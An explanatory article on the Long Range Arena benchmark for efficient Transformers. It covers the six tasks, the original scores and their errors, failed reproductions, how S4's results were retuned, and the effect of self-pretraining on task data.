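Generality means that every efficient Transformer should be able to run every task. Each LRA task therefore requires only a single label per input, which even models that can't generate text step by step, such as Linformer, can produce. Simplicity means leaving out whatever makes scores hard to compare. LRA therefore excludes data augmentation and pretraining, which could raise a model's score regardless of its design. Question answering would have been a poor fit because successful systems often need pretraining and a separate model to find relevant documents.

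The tasks also had to be hard enough to leave room for improvement, unlike the short-text tasks in the Linformer paper, on which Linformer and the ordinary Transformer scored nearly the same. LRA's inputs are much longer, at 1,000 to 16,000 items. Tay and colleagues did not think long inputs were enough, and they doubted that next-word prediction tests long-range ability. They cite a study in which LSTM language models with attention rarely attended more than seven words back, though they note that Transformer-XL is sensitive to about 900 tokens of context.

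Diversity means the tasks should test different abilities, such as handling nested structure or the layout of a picture, so that the ranking doesn't depend on data from a single field. The tasks were also meant to need little compute, so that smaller groups could run them. As a result, LRA's models are small, with three to six layers, and it is uncertain how well their ranking carries over to large pretrained models.

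### The six tasks

| Task | Input | Length | Possible answers | Accuracy from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ListOps | Nested operations on digits | Up to 2,000 symbols | 10 | About 10% |
| Text | A film review | Up to 4,000 bytes | 2 | 50% |
| Retrieval | Two research papers | 4,000 bytes each | 2 | 50% |
| Image | A grey CIFAR-10 picture | 1,024 pixels | 10 | 10% |
| Pathfinder | A drawing of dashed paths | 1,024 pixels | 2 | 50% |
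| Path-X | A larger drawing of dashed paths | 16,384 pixels | 2 | 50% |

A short ListOps input looks like this: [MAX 4 3 [MIN 2 3] 1 0 [MEDIAN 1 5 8 9 2]]. The inner lists evaluate to 2 and 5, so the answer is the largest of 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 and 5, which is 5. A fourth operation adds up the list and keeps only the last digit. *ListOps* (Nangia and Bowman, 2018) introduced the original task to test whether models can work out nested structure. A model that reads from left to right has to remember every operation that is still open, so the task gets harder as the nesting gets deeper. The paper's LSTM never got above 74.4% accuracy, even with a 1,024-dimensional state, while a tree-shaped network that received the correct nesting reached 98.7% with 128 dimensions. A low score on LRA's longer version could therefore mean either that a model can't connect distant symbols or that it can't parse the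 nesting.

The Text task is to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. Because the input is bytes, the model also has to learn where words begin and how they combine into phrases. Tay and colleagues contrast this with predicting the next character, where a model can predict the "e" after "appl" without using any earlier text.

In Retrieval, the model decides whether there is a citation link between two papers from the ACL Anthology Network, a collection of research on computational linguistics. It reads each paper separately and compresses it into one list of numbers, $X_1$ for one paper and $X_2$ for the other. A small classifier then gets

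$$[X_1,\; X_2,\; X_1 * X_2,\; X_1 - X_2],$$

where the product and the difference are taken item by item. LRA doesn't allow attention between the two papers, so a model can't match a phrase in one directly with the same phrase in the other. The task is usually counted as 8,000 bytes long, but no model has to relate items more than 4,000 bytes apart within one input.

The Image task uses greyscale CIFAR-10 pictures in which each pixel is one of 256 symbols. Pathfinder comes from a vision research paper, *Learning long-range spatial dependencies with horizontal gated recurrent units* (Linsley, Kim and colleagues, 2018). Each picture contains two long dashed paths, several shorter distractor paths and two small circles. The model has to decide whether the circles lie at the two ends of one path or on different paths. Counting the long paths or circles doesn't help, because their number is the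 same in every picture.

The original drawings had 150 by 150 pixels and long paths of 6, 9 or 14 dashes, with a million pictures for each length. People find the task easy, but the accuracy of convolutional networks fell sharply as the paths got longer. A network with a single recurrent layer, which passes information between nearby positions eight times, lost almost no accuracy. LRA uses its own drawings of 32 by 32 pixels, with 160,000 for training and 20,000 each for tuning and testing, according to *State-Space Modeling in Long Sequence Processing* (2024). Path-X uses drawings of 128 by 128 pixels, much closer to the original size.

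LRA didn't at first provide all the data files a common testbed needs. The project's instructions, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Long Range Arena for Benchmarking Efficient Transformers*, link to finished files for ListOps and take Text and Image from a public software library. For Retrieval, the project could release only the labels and the identifiers of the paired papers, so users had to download the papers and extract the text. For Pathfinder, it provided the code that generates the drawings, but the exact splits were still in preparation. This left room for differences in preprocessing, and later papers did prepare some of the data differently.

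### Required attention span

Tay and colleagues also tried to measure whether their tasks need distant information. They defined the required attention span as the average distance between an item and the items it attends to, weighted by attention. For an input of $n$ items, this is

$$\text{span} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} a_{ij}\,|i-j|,$$

where $a_{ij}$ is the weight that item $i$ gives to item $j$, and the weights for each $i$ add up to one. Suppose item 10 gives a weight of 0.8 to item 9 and 0.2 to item 510. It contributes 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 500 = 100.8, although most of its attention goes to its neighbour.

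For each task, they took their best ordinary Transformer, computed the span of every attention module on 1,000 random validation examples, and averaged the results. They found the spans "rather high" on all the tasks and concluded that a Transformer has to do more than combine local information. In a footnote, they add that a better model might need to attend only to shorter ranges.

That caveat is more serious than a footnote suggests, because the formula measures what one trained model does, which may not be what the task requires. A model that hasn't learned where to attend and spreads its attention evenly over the input still has a span of about $n/3$, or 341 for a picture of 1,024 pixels. The Transformer also did poorly on some of these tasks. Its accuracy on Retrieval was 57.46%, where guessing gives 50%, so its attention is weak evidence of what matching citations requires. Later experiments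 tested more directly how much distant context the tasks need.

### When researchers may copy the scores

Tay and colleagues let researchers copy old scores into a new table, instead of rerunning every model, if they meet three conditions.

- The new model has the same size as the models in the original table.
- It uses no pretraining.
- The basic setup stays the same. Switching Text from characters to words would break this rule, and so would giving a model information about rows and columns on Image.

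The project's instructions on Ecosyste.ms describe two ways of using LRA. In the "apples-to-apples" setting, researchers keep the defaults, including the embedding size, hidden size and number of layers, and the new model may have at most 10% more parameters than the base Transformer. In the "free-for-all" setting, they may change anything about the model, but then they can't copy the published scores and can rerun the older models under the new conditions instead. *Sliced ReLU attention* (2025) takes the second approach. It reimplements the tasks in other software, uses different model sizes and trains an ordinary Transformer in the same framework for comparison.

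The rules specify model size more clearly than training. *Luna*, which introduced another efficient Transformer, followed LRA's configurations closely on the other tasks but trained for 20,000 steps on Retrieval instead of 5,000, to make sure the models converged. A table in *FLARE* (2025) lists the ordinary Transformer at 77.18% on Retrieval, almost 20 points above its original score, and longer training probably explains at least part of that gap.

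Only results that the LRA team has checked and run in its own code count as official. The project lists other groups' results separately so that researchers won't treat the table as a contest. Two of these, IGLOO and TLB, averaged 62.25 and 66.48, and both scored about 82% on Text, about 16 points above the best official model. Researchers still report LRA scores for new designs, for example in *Block-Biased Mamba for Long-Range Sequence Processing* (2025).

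### The first scores

The table gives test accuracy in percent. The average covers the five tasks shown.

| Model | ListOps | Text | Retrieval | Image | Pathfinder | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigBird | 36.05 | 64.02 | 59.29 | 40.83 | 74.87 | 55.01 |
| Transformer | 36.37 | 64.27 | 57.46 | 42.44 | 71.40 | 54.39 |
| Longformer | 35.63 | 62.85 | 56.89 | 42.22 | 69.71 | 53.46 |
| Synthesizer | 36.99 | 61.68 | 54.67 | 41.61 | 69.45 | 52.88 |
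| Sinkhorn | 33.67 | 61.20 | 53.83 | 41.23 | 67.45 | 51.48 |
| Performer | 18.01 | 65.40 | 53.82 | 42.77 | 77.05 | 51.41 |
| Linformer | 35.70 | 53.94 | 52.27 | 38.56 | 76.34 | 51.36 |
| Sparse Transformer | 17.07 | 63.58 | 59.59 | 44.24 | 71.71 | 51.24 |
| Reformer | 37.27 | 56.10 | 53.40 | 38.07 | 68.50 | 50.67 |
| Linear Transformer | 16.13 | 65.90 | 53.09 | 42.34 | 75.30 | 50.55 |
| Local attention | 15.82 | 52.98 | 53.39 | 41.46 | 66.63 | 46.06 |

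Path-X is missing because no model did better than guessing, whether it was trained on Path-X from scratch or had already learned Pathfinder. Since the question is the same in both tasks, Tay and colleagues concluded that the extreme length of the input can stop a model from learning anything.

BigBird had the best average score but was not the best on any single task. It beat the ordinary Transformer by only 0.62 points, and the table does not show how much scores vary between training runs. The other nine designs all averaged less than the Transformer. BigBird also trained only slightly faster, completing 1.5 steps a second on inputs of 4,000 tokens, compared with 1.4 for the Transformer and 8.0 for Performer.

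The averages depend heavily on ListOps, where seven models scored between 33% and 38% and four scored between 15% and 19%, not far above guessing. This gap of about 20 points changes the average by about four points, more than the difference between second place and tenth. Tay and colleagues suggest that Performer and the Linear Transformer, which work in a similar way, may be worse at nested structure. These two models had the best scores on Text.

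An arithmetic error in the original table reverses the order of Sinkhorn and Performer. The table gives Sinkhorn an average of 51.39, just below Performer, but Sinkhorn's five scores average 51.48, just above. Choromanski and colleagues reprinted the table and claimed that Performer had the best LRA score among "scalable" models, which they defined as those that process more than 100 examples a second. Sinkhorn also meets this definition, since it completed 5.3 steps a second at 4,000 tokens with 32 examples per step, or about 170 examples a second. With the correct average, Sinkhorn beats Performer by 0.07 points, a difference too small to matter in practice.

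On Image, the models did far better on the training pictures than on the test pictures.

| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 69.45 | 42.44 |
| Local attention | 63.19 | 41.46 |
| Linformer | 97.23 | 38.56 |
| Synthesizer | 97.31 | 41.61 |

Linformer and Synthesizer had almost memorized the training pictures. Tay and colleagues tried various ways to discourage memorization in every model, but a large gap remained between training and test accuracy. A convolutional network reached 89.21% on the same grey pictures without data augmentation, so the pictures are not especially hard to classify. The Transformers lacked useful assumptions about images. In a trained Transformer, the learned representations of similar shades were only roughly similar, and giving the model the relative positions of pixels in the two-dimensional picture raised its test accuracy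 to 61.72%. LRA's rules forbid that change. The Image score therefore largely reflects how well a model can work out the layout of a picture from a limited number of examples, and handling long-range dependencies is only part of that task.

Tay and colleagues did not claim that the table settles which design is best, since tuning might reorder the models. They searched extensively for good settings on the Image task, but chose the ones that worked best on average across all the models. According to the project's instructions, tuning was not a priority overall, and researchers are invited to submit better settings for existing models.

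### How the choice of tasks changes the ranking

Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021), three of whom were members of the LRA team, argued in *The Benchmark Lottery* that a method can look superior for reasons that have little to do with its quality, including the choice of tasks. When they ranked the LRA models again on different combinations of the five tasks, the top three changed frequently.

The effect of dropping a single task is easy to check against the original scores.

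| Task left out | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | BigBird | Transformer | Longformer |
| Text | BigBird | Transformer | Longformer |
| Retrieval | BigBird | Transformer | Longformer |
| Image | BigBird | Transformer | Longformer |
| Pathfinder | Transformer | BigBird | Longformer |
| ListOps | Sparse Transformer | Performer | BigBird |

Removing Text, Retrieval or Image does not change the top of the ranking. Removing ListOps moves the Sparse Transformer from eighth place to first and Performer from sixth to second, and leaves the top three within 0.03 points of one another. So when only one task is removed, most of the instability in the ranking comes from ListOps.

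Smaller sets of tasks give more varied results. Seven of the eleven models come first in at least one of the 31 possible combinations of the five tasks. BigBird wins 12 combinations, the Sparse Transformer six and the ordinary Transformer five. The appendix of Dehghani and colleagues lists 26 combinations, and eight of the top threes it gives don't match the original LRA scores. The winner changes only for Text, Retrieval and Pathfinder together, where BigBird should be ahead of Performer, and the errors don't affect their conclusion.

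The ranking also depends on how scores are combined. Dehghani and colleagues note that a plain average favours well-rounded models over those that excel at one thing, and they mention averaging each model's rank across tasks as an alternative. On LRA, this would put the ordinary Transformer first with an average rank of 3.6, followed by Performer at 4.0, the Sparse Transformer at 4.2 and BigBird at 4.6. BigBird falls to fourth mainly because it ranked ninth on Image, where it was less than two points behind the Transformer.

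The same problem occurs on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks. Dehghani and colleagues compared more than 55 models on all 70 possible choices of four of these tasks. Six different models came first, and almost 60 of the 70 choices produced different top threes. They also found that weak models rarely benefit from a lucky choice of tasks. This holds on LRA too, where local attention and Sinkhorn don't reach the top three in any combination. LRA's average is therefore better for identifying poor designs than for choosing between good ones. For someone who wants to classify long documents, the scores on Text and Retrieval are more useful than an average that also depends on nested arithmetic.

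## The Long Range Arena as later papers ran it

LRA's rules let researchers copy the 2020 scores into a new table only if they keep the model size and the basic setup. Later papers kept the task names, but many changed the input length, symbols, model size or training length. Two groups reran some of the original models with LRA's own code, and both got scores that differed from the published ones.

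### Six tasks, several preparations

Papers that build on S4 mostly share one way of preparing the data, which differs from the 2020 version on most tasks.

| Task | Tay and colleagues | Papers that build on S4 | Other versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ListOps | Up to 2,000 symbols | Up to 2,048 symbols from a set of 17 | Round brackets removed |
| Text | Up to 4,000 bytes, or the best of four lengths | Up to 4,096 symbols from a set of 129 | Up to 1,000 or 2,048 |
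| Retrieval | 4,000 bytes per paper | Up to 4,000 symbols per paper from a set of 97 | – |
| Image | 1,024 grey pixels as symbols | 1,024 grey pixels as numbers | – |
| Pathfinder | 1,024 pixels | 1,024 pixels | The intermediate of three difficulty levels |
| Path-X | 16,384 pixels | 16,384 pixels | A larger drawing, PathX-256 |

The main text of the LRA paper describes inputs of up to 4,000 bytes for the Text task, but according to its appendix, Tay and colleagues tried four lengths from 1,000 to 4,000 and kept the best. *AIRE-Prune* (2026), *State-Free Inference of State-Space Models* (2024) and Romero's *The Good, the Efficient and the Inductive Biases* (2024) all give a maximum of 4,096 symbols from an alphabet of 129. *Sparse Factorization of Large Square Matrices* (2021) uses a fixed length of 4,000. Amos and colleagues use 2,048, and *Memory-efficient Transformers via Top-k Attention*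 (2021), which uses LRA's own code and default model settings, uses 1,000.

The shorter limits probably change accuracy only a little. Zaheer and colleagues found that 14% of the same reviews are longer than 512 tokens, which is somewhere above 2,000 characters, so a limit of 2,048 should shorten fewer than one review in five. However, the shorter limits weaken any claim about inputs of 4,000 items, because the model never receives one.

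The ListOps files contain round brackets, which *Sparse Factorization of Large Square Matrices* says to remove. Papers that build on S4 also merge each opening square bracket with its operator, so that [MEDIAN 1 5 8 9 2] is seven symbols long instead of eight. Ten digits, four operators and a closing bracket make 15 distinct symbols, and the other two of the 17 are probably fillers such as padding. The merger shortens the input slightly, and the model doesn't have to learn that a bracket and its operator belong together. *Eigenvalues as a Metric for Memory Dynamics in Sequence Models* (2025) lists the task's operations as mean, median, maximum and minimum, where LRA has a sum modulo 10 instead of a mean. This is probably a mistake in the description, since the paper says it uses LRA's data.

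For Retrieval, *AIRE-Prune* and *State-Free Inference of State-Space Models* report the same data split, with 147,086 pairs of papers for training, 18,090 for tuning and 17,437 for testing. The matching counts suggest that both used the same pairs, but the LRA project could release only labels and identifiers, so the extracted text may differ. *Learning in the Recurrent State* (2024) gives the maximum length as 8,000, which is the total for the two papers in a pair.

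Pathfinder has easy, intermediate and hard sets, with longer curves in the harder sets. All three have the same image size and the same two possible answers, so a reader can't tell from the name and the input length which set a paper used.

### Two attempts to repeat the 2020 scores

Ren and colleagues, who were comparing their model Combiner with earlier efficient Transformers, could not reproduce the Pathfinder scores with LRA's code. They contacted the LRA team, but the problem remained, so they reran all eleven models on the intermediate set. These are five of the eleven:

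| Model | Pathfinder, 2020 | Intermediate set, Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 71.40 | 88.81 |
| Performer | 77.05 | 88.76 |
| Linformer | 76.34 | 86.17 |
| Local attention | 66.63 | 84.64 |
| Sinkhorn | 67.45 | 73.36 |

Scores rose by 6 to 18 points across the eleven models, and the ranking changed. The ordinary Transformer moved from sixth place to first, and local attention from last to seventh. The better version of Combiner averaged 58.34 over five tasks, half a point more than the Transformer's 57.87 in the same table. Measured against the Transformer's published score of 54.39, its lead would be four points.

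Ren and colleagues say they took the scores for the other four tasks from the 2020 table, but their ListOps scores differ from the table's for all eleven models. Most of the differences are about a point or less, but Performer has 36.00 instead of 18.01, and the Sparse Transformer has 35.78 instead of 17.07. With the 2020 ListOps score, Performer's average would be 53.75 instead of 57.35. One possible cause is how a model's outputs are turned into a single answer. For each model, Ren and colleagues tried both averaging the outputs over all positions and reading the answer off one special token, and kept the better result. If they also reran ListOps, this could explain the two large differences.

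Lee-Thorp, Ainslie and colleagues (2021) made the second attempt in *FNet*, which replaces attention with a Fourier transform, a fixed formula that mixes all positions and has no learned parameters. They found that the LRA paper omits some settings and gives others that differ from the code. For Pathfinder, the paper gives a learning rate of 0.01 and the code uses 0.001, which worked better for every model they tried. For Image, the paper recommends three layers, but one layer worked best for all of their models.

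Lee-Thorp and colleagues' own run of the ordinary Transformer averaged 55.83, compared with 54.39 in 2020. The whole gain came from Pathfinder, where it scored 80.38 instead of 71.40. Its average on the other four tasks fell slightly, from 50.1 to 49.7. FNet averaged 55.30. That would have put it first in the 2020 table, just ahead of BigBird, but it is lower than the score of their own Transformer. They printed both Transformers' scores, so readers can see that FNet's rank depends on which one is used.

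Lee-Thorp and colleagues also warn that scores on Text and Retrieval can vary quite a bit from run to run, especially for the Transformer, and they report their best results. Random variation also affects the 2020 Text scores, because keeping the best of four input lengths raises a score even if the length makes no difference. If four runs differ only by chance, the best is on average about one standard deviation above a typical run.

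Copying scores can also introduce errors. The *FNet* table lists Synthesizer's Retrieval score as 64.67, but the 2020 table has 54.67. The average printed beside it, 52.88, is correct only with the lower score.

### Averaging over five tasks or six

The 2020 Transformer has two published averages, 54.39 and 53.66, and both come from the same experiment. The first covers the five tasks on which the models did better than guessing. Gu and colleagues average over all six and count a failed Path-X as 50, the score from guessing:

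$$\frac{36.37 + 64.27 + 57.46 + 42.44 + 71.40 + 50}{6} = 53.66.$$

Under this convention, failing Path-X pulls a model's average towards 50. BigBird falls from 55.01 to 54.17, which is below the Transformer's five-task average, so a table that mixes the two conventions can reverse the order of the two models. Local attention rises from 46.06 to 46.71 because its five-task average was below 50. The 50 also covers different kinds of failure. When Lee-Thorp and colleagues ran the Transformer on Path-X, it ran out of memory and never produced any guesses.

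The convention matters much more when one model solves Path-X and another doesn't. Gu and colleagues compared S4 with S4D, a simpler version with a diagonal state matrix. On the first five tasks, the S4D-Lin variant averages 84.07 and S4 averages 84.03. S4D-Lin failed Path-X, a yes-or-no task, so its six-task average is 78.39, nearly eight points below S4's 86.09.

### How S4 went from 80.48 to 86.09

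S4 averaged 80.48 in the first version of its paper. *How to Train Your HiPPO* (Gu et al., 2022) reported 86.09 after retuning it, and S4's developers then put the new scores into the original paper's main table. Papers that cite S4 can therefore give either number, depending on when their authors copied it.

| Task | First version | Retuned | Gain | Layers × width, first | Layers × width, retuned |
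|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ListOps | 58.35 | 59.60 | 1.25 | 6 × 128 | 8 × 128 |
| Text | 76.02 | 86.82 | 10.80 | 4 × 64 | 6 × 256 |
| Retrieval | 87.09 | 90.90 | 3.81 | 6 × 256 | 6 × 256 |
| Image | 87.26 | 88.65 | 1.39 | 6 × 512 | 6 × 512 |
| Pathfinder | 86.05 | 94.20 | 8.15 | 6 × 256 | 6 × 256 |
| Path-X | 88.10 | 96.35 | 8.25 | 6 × 256 | 6 × 256 |

Text, Pathfinder and Path-X account for four fifths of the rise. S4's developers describe the retuned S4 as the same model with only minor changes to its settings. The list of changes that Gu and colleagues give includes two that most people would call architecture. The original S4 layer was causal, and the new one reads in both directions. The step that mixes a layer's features changed too. It used to multiply the features $y$ by one learned matrix, $Wy$, and now computes

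$$(W_1 y) \circ \sigma(W_2 y),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes each number to between 0 and 1 and $\circ$ multiplies item by item. The second matrix thus controls how much of each feature passes through. The changes to training were a different schedule for lowering the learning rate, a penalty on large weights, and almost no dropout (randomly switching off parts of the model during training).

Gu and colleagues made these changes together, so nobody can divide the 5.6 points exactly among them. Data preparation probably contributed nothing, because they say they followed the setup of the original S4 paper apart from the architecture and the settings. Size may have mattered on Text. Counting only the mixing matrices, the first Text model had 4 × 64² ≈ 16,000 weights and the retuned one has 6 × 2 × 256² ≈ 786,000, 48 times as many. But the Pathfinder model kept the same layers and width, added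 only the second matrix, and still gained eight points. On ListOps, Gu and colleagues got very similar results with much smaller models, and on Image the extra width made no significant difference.

Reading in both directions plausibly explains part of the gain on the path tasks, since a path can run up the picture as well as down. The closest evidence comes from speech, where the bidirectional S4 scored about 2.5 points higher than the causal one on the 35-word version of Speech Commands.

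For Path-X, the retuned S4 also depended on knowledge about the task. Each feature in S4 has a step size $\Delta$, and an input's influence on that feature fades roughly as $e^{-\Delta k}$ after $k$ more items. S4 normally starts with step sizes between 0.001 and 0.1, which suit dependencies of about 10 to 1,000 items, but Path-X sequences have 16,384 items. With $\Delta = 0.001$, the first pixel's influence at the end of the sequence is about $e^{-16.4}$, less than a ten-millionth of its original strength. With $\Delta = 0.0001$, it is about $e^{-1.6}$, or a fifth.

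The retuned model started from step sizes between 0.0001 and 0.01, a range that *How to Train Your HiPPO* explains by the known length of the dependencies in Path-X. The model solved the task inconsistently when the minimum was too small, but every time with a good minimum. Training can adjust the step sizes later, but a researcher who doesn't know how far apart the relevant items are has to search for a good starting range. An ordinary Transformer has no comparable setting.

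The same setting affects how to interpret failures on Path-X. In 2022, a variant called S4-FouT failed the task, which lowered its six-task average to 77.90, although it scored within two points of S4 on each of the other five tasks. *How to Train Your HiPPO* attributes the failure to the variant's finite window, which limits how much of the input each feature can use. But *Uncovering the Spectral Bias in Diagonal State Space Models* (2025) finds that state space models with this kind of Fourier initialization can learn Path-X when the step size suits the task, and attributes the earlier failures to the difficulty of choosing it. The later explanation seems better, because S4-FouT's window is $2/\Delta$ items, which is 20,000 at $\Delta = 0.0001$, longer than the whole drawing. At least some of the Path-X runs marked as failures in published tables may have failed only because nobody had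 found the right settings.

### Model size, training time and the copying rule

Tables that compare S4 with the 2020 Transformers use copied scores for the Transformers, so LRA's limits on layers, width and parameters apply.

S4 breaks the rule on layers and width. On ListOps, Tay and colleagues used six layers of width 512, while the retuned S4 has eight layers of width 128. Whether S4 meets the limit on parameters depends on which Transformer counts as the base. The appendix of the LRA paper describes a Transformer for Text with six layers and feed-forward blocks that expand 512 features to 2,048 and then reduce them to 512. Those blocks alone have 6 × 2 × 512 × 2,048 ≈ 12.6 million weights, so if this model is the base, S4's roughly 0.8 million parameters are far below the limit.

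Other papers describe a much smaller base model. *Memory-efficient Transformers via Top-k Attention* reports four layers of width 256 for Text with LRA's default settings, which gives about 2.1 million weights in the feed-forward blocks. S4's developers, who followed LRA's protocol to compare speeds, used a Transformer with roughly 600,000 parameters in total. If that Transformer set the limit, the retuned S4 for Text would exceed it, and the one for Image, with 3.1 million mixing weights, would be about five times the limit.

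Some later models are small by these standards. In *Learning in the Recurrent State*, the ListOps model has 260,000 parameters and the Retrieval model has one million. Models with fewer parameters than the baseline don't gain an unfair advantage from their size, and S4's scores on ListOps suggest that size did not limit the Transformers' scores on that task.

Training time is a more serious difference, and the rules barely cover it. Tay and colleagues trained their ListOps models for 5,000 steps, while *Memory-efficient Transformers via Top-k Attention* used 20,000 and *Learning in the Recurrent State* used 300,000. On Retrieval, the retuned S4 trained for 20 epochs on 147,086 pairs in batches of 64, or about 46,000 steps, compared with 5,000 in the original LRA runs.

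Longer training can't explain all of S4's lead. Its developers report that it beat every earlier score on Image after a single pass over the training pictures, and that most of their runs went on far longer than they needed to set a record, although results often kept improving. But the 2020 Transformers never had the same chance to improve, and Amos and colleagues also argue that training from random weights exaggerates the gap. The first S4's six-task average was 26.8 points above the Transformer's. Retuning S4 widened the lead to 32.4 points, while the Transformer's score stayed as it was in 2020.

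### LRA in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use LRA, but not always with the same tasks. *Eigenvalues as a Metric for Memory Dynamics in Sequence Models* uses only ListOps, Text and Image, and trains its models under one protocol. *Uncovering the Spectral Bias in Diagonal State Space Models* adds PathX-256, which should have 65,536 pixels if the name follows the pattern of PathX-128. An average that includes PathX-256 would be a third kind of LRA average.

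*AIRE-Prune*, published in February 2026, presents a method for removing parts of a trained state space model's memory and tests it on LRA with code from S5. The testbed works well for this purpose because the comparison that matters is between the full and reduced models on identical data, which doesn't require scores from other papers.

Copied baselines are riskier. An ordinary Transformer with an average of 54.39 or 53.66 in a recent table is almost certainly the 2020 run, which had short training and a disputed Pathfinder score. Other recent tables use stronger Transformers, such as the one in *FLARE* that scores 77.18 on Retrieval instead of 57.46. Replacing that one score would raise the Transformer's five-task average from 54.39 to 58.33, higher than any model's average in the original table.

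## Pretraining on the task data alone

In *Never Train from Scratch*, Amos and colleagues tried to get the benefit of pretraining without outside data, which the Long Range Arena was designed to exclude. They pretrained each model on the task's own training inputs, without the labels, and then trained it on the labels as usual. A Transformer pretrained this way scored about as well as S4, which had beaten the published Transformer average by 32 points.

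### How self-pretraining works

In masked self-pretraining, the program hides a random share of each input and the model has to fill in the gaps. Amos and colleagues hid 50% of the pixels in the image tasks, 15% of the characters in the text tasks and 10% of the symbols in ListOps. A CIFAR-10 picture thus loses 512 of its 1,024 pixels. The loss counts only errors on the hidden items:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{t \in M} \ell(\hat{x}_t, x_t),$$

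where $M$ is the set of hidden positions, $x_t$ is the original item, $\hat{x}_t$ is the model's guess and $\ell$ measures the error. In causal self-pretraining, the model predicts every item from the ones before it, as a language model does. In both cases, the researchers then replace the output layer and fine-tune the model on the labels.

With pretraining on the task data alone, researchers don't have to agree on a pretraining corpus, and no architecture sees more data than another. The method also takes fairly little compute. Most of the runs were limited to 24 hours on one GPU, whereas the large-corpus pretraining in *Simple Local Attentions Remain Competitive for Long-Context Tasks* took about two days on 32 GPUs.

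### Results with LRA's own model sizes

Amos and colleagues first kept the layers and widths of the 2020 Transformer. Its average score over six tasks rose from 53.66 to 81.34 with masked self-pretraining and to 81.81 with causal self-pretraining. On Path-X, where no 2020 model had done better than guessing, it reached 87.73% with masked and 88.05% with causal self-pretraining.

The 53.66 comes from the 2020 table, so the rise also includes the effects of every other difference between the two experiments. In *Towards Understanding Self-Pretraining for Sequence Classification*, Coser, Zollo and colleagues (2026) used the newer code to train the same models with and without self-pretraining. They left out Path-X, which takes about 16 times as much compute as Pathfinder.

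| Task | Transformer, 2020 | No pretraining, Coser and colleagues | Self-pretrained, Coser and colleagues | Self-pretrained (masked), Amos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ListOps | 36.37 | 40.2 | 56 | 59.75 |
| Text | 64.27 | 65.3 | 89 | 89.27 |
| Retrieval | 57.46 | 77.6 | 88 | 88.64 |
| Image | 42.44 | 49.9 | 72 | 74.22 |
| Pathfinder | 71.40 | 67 | 85 | 88.45 |
| Average of the five | 54.39 | 60.0 | 78.0 | 80.07 |

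The newer code averaged 60.0 without pretraining, so about a fifth of the rise from 54.39 to 80.07 did not come from self-pretraining. Most of that fifth comes from Retrieval, probably because the 2020 models trained on it for only 5,000 steps. The remaining gain of about 20 points is still very large. Coser and colleagues report the best held-out accuracy reached during each run, which inflates their scores a little in both columns.

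The gain on ListOps is odd because the digits in the lists are random, and a model can rarely work out a hidden digit from the rest. Self-pretraining must therefore help in some way other than teaching the model to predict the content well.

### How much of S4's lead survives

Amos and colleagues then used larger Transformers, such as six layers of width 256 for Image instead of three of width 64. They also switched to rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that grows with its position, so the attention score depends on how far apart two items are. Their results for these Transformers and for S4 fill in the kind of two-by-two table that the long-document comparisons lacked.

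| | No pretraining | Self-pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| Larger Transformer with rotary encoding | 74.28 | 86.21 |
| S4 | 86.09 | 86.75 |
| S4's lead | 11.81 | 0.54 |

The 86.75 average for S4 seems to be an error, since its six scores average 86.93, but its lead would still be only 0.7 points. Size, rotary encoding and better training had already cut S4's lead from 32.4 points to 11.8 before pretraining, and self-pretraining removed nearly all of the rest. Among the self-pretrained models, the Transformer did better on ListOps, Text and Retrieval, and S4 did better on the three image tasks, with its largest lead on Path-X (96.94% to 92.98%).

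The near-tie depends on model size. On Image, Amos and colleagues tested both designs with 100,000 to 10 million parameters. From one million parameters up, self-pretraining reduced S4's lead from 8–14 points to 2–4. With 100,000 or 300,000 parameters, S4 was still 9 to 10 points ahead after self-pretraining. S4's built-in assumptions therefore still help small models, at least on this task.

They also tested how much S4's elaborate design matters. A diagonal linear recurrence is a much simpler model, in which each number in the state evolves on its own:

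$$x_n = \Lambda x_{n-1} + \mathbf{1}u_n, \qquad y_n = C x_n,$$

where $\Lambda$ is a diagonal matrix and $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones. They started S4 and this recurrence either from values designed to preserve distant information or from small random values. The averages cover ListOps, Text, Image and Path-X.

| Model and starting values | No pretraining | Self-pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| S4, designed | 82.85 | 84.47 |
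| S4, random | 74.33 | 82.75 |
| Diagonal recurrence, designed | 77.33 | 83.37 |
| Diagonal recurrence, random | 55.00 | 80.47 |

Pretraining narrows the gap between the best and worst versions from 28 points to four. On Path-X, it raises the simplest version from chance accuracy to 94.59%. These results suggest that S4's careful mathematical design mostly saves the model from having to learn something it can learn from the training inputs. Without the pretraining results, a reader would conclude that long-range tasks require that design.

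The learned filters support this reading. After self-pretraining on Path-X, S4's filters had peaks at intervals matching the image's 128-pixel width, so the model had learned the image's vertical layout from the pixels alone. On Text, the filters faded faster with distance than S4's usual initial filters.

On PathX-256, whose drawings have 65,536 pixels, self-pretraining raised S4 from 67.82% to 87.11%. A Transformer needed too much computation to run, so this result shows that pretraining can greatly help S4 but does not compare architectures. In 2025, *Uncovering the Spectral Bias in Diagonal State Space Models* successfully trained a state space model on PathX-256 without pretraining. In earlier models, one step size controls both how fast each part of the state fades and how fast it oscillates. The paper separated the two and spread the oscillation frequencies evenly. Better starting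 values can therefore provide some of the benefit of self-pretraining, though researchers first have to find them.

Self-pretraining helps more when there is less data. Amos and colleagues trained S4 on subsets of Image and Text as small as 0.5% of the training examples, which is about 225 pictures for Image. The gain was modest with the full data and as large as 30% on small subsets. They ran this experiment only with S4, so it is unclear whether the gap between S4 and Transformers also changes with less data.

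### A model pretrained on outside text

Amos and colleagues also tried the usual alternative, a model pretrained on a large corpus. They used Pythia 70M, a Transformer language model with 70 million parameters, trained on the Pile, which is mostly English text. They fine-tuned it on LRA and compared it with the same architecture started from random weights. They report averages of 68.04 for the pretrained model and 62.76 for the randomly initialized one, but the first covers six tasks, with Path-X counted as 50, and the second covers five. The table averages both over the same tasks.

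| | Five tasks | Six tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, random weights | 62.76 | 60.63 |
| Pythia, pretrained on the Pile | 71.64 | 68.04 |
| Transformer with rotary encoding, no pretraining | 72.19 | 74.28 |
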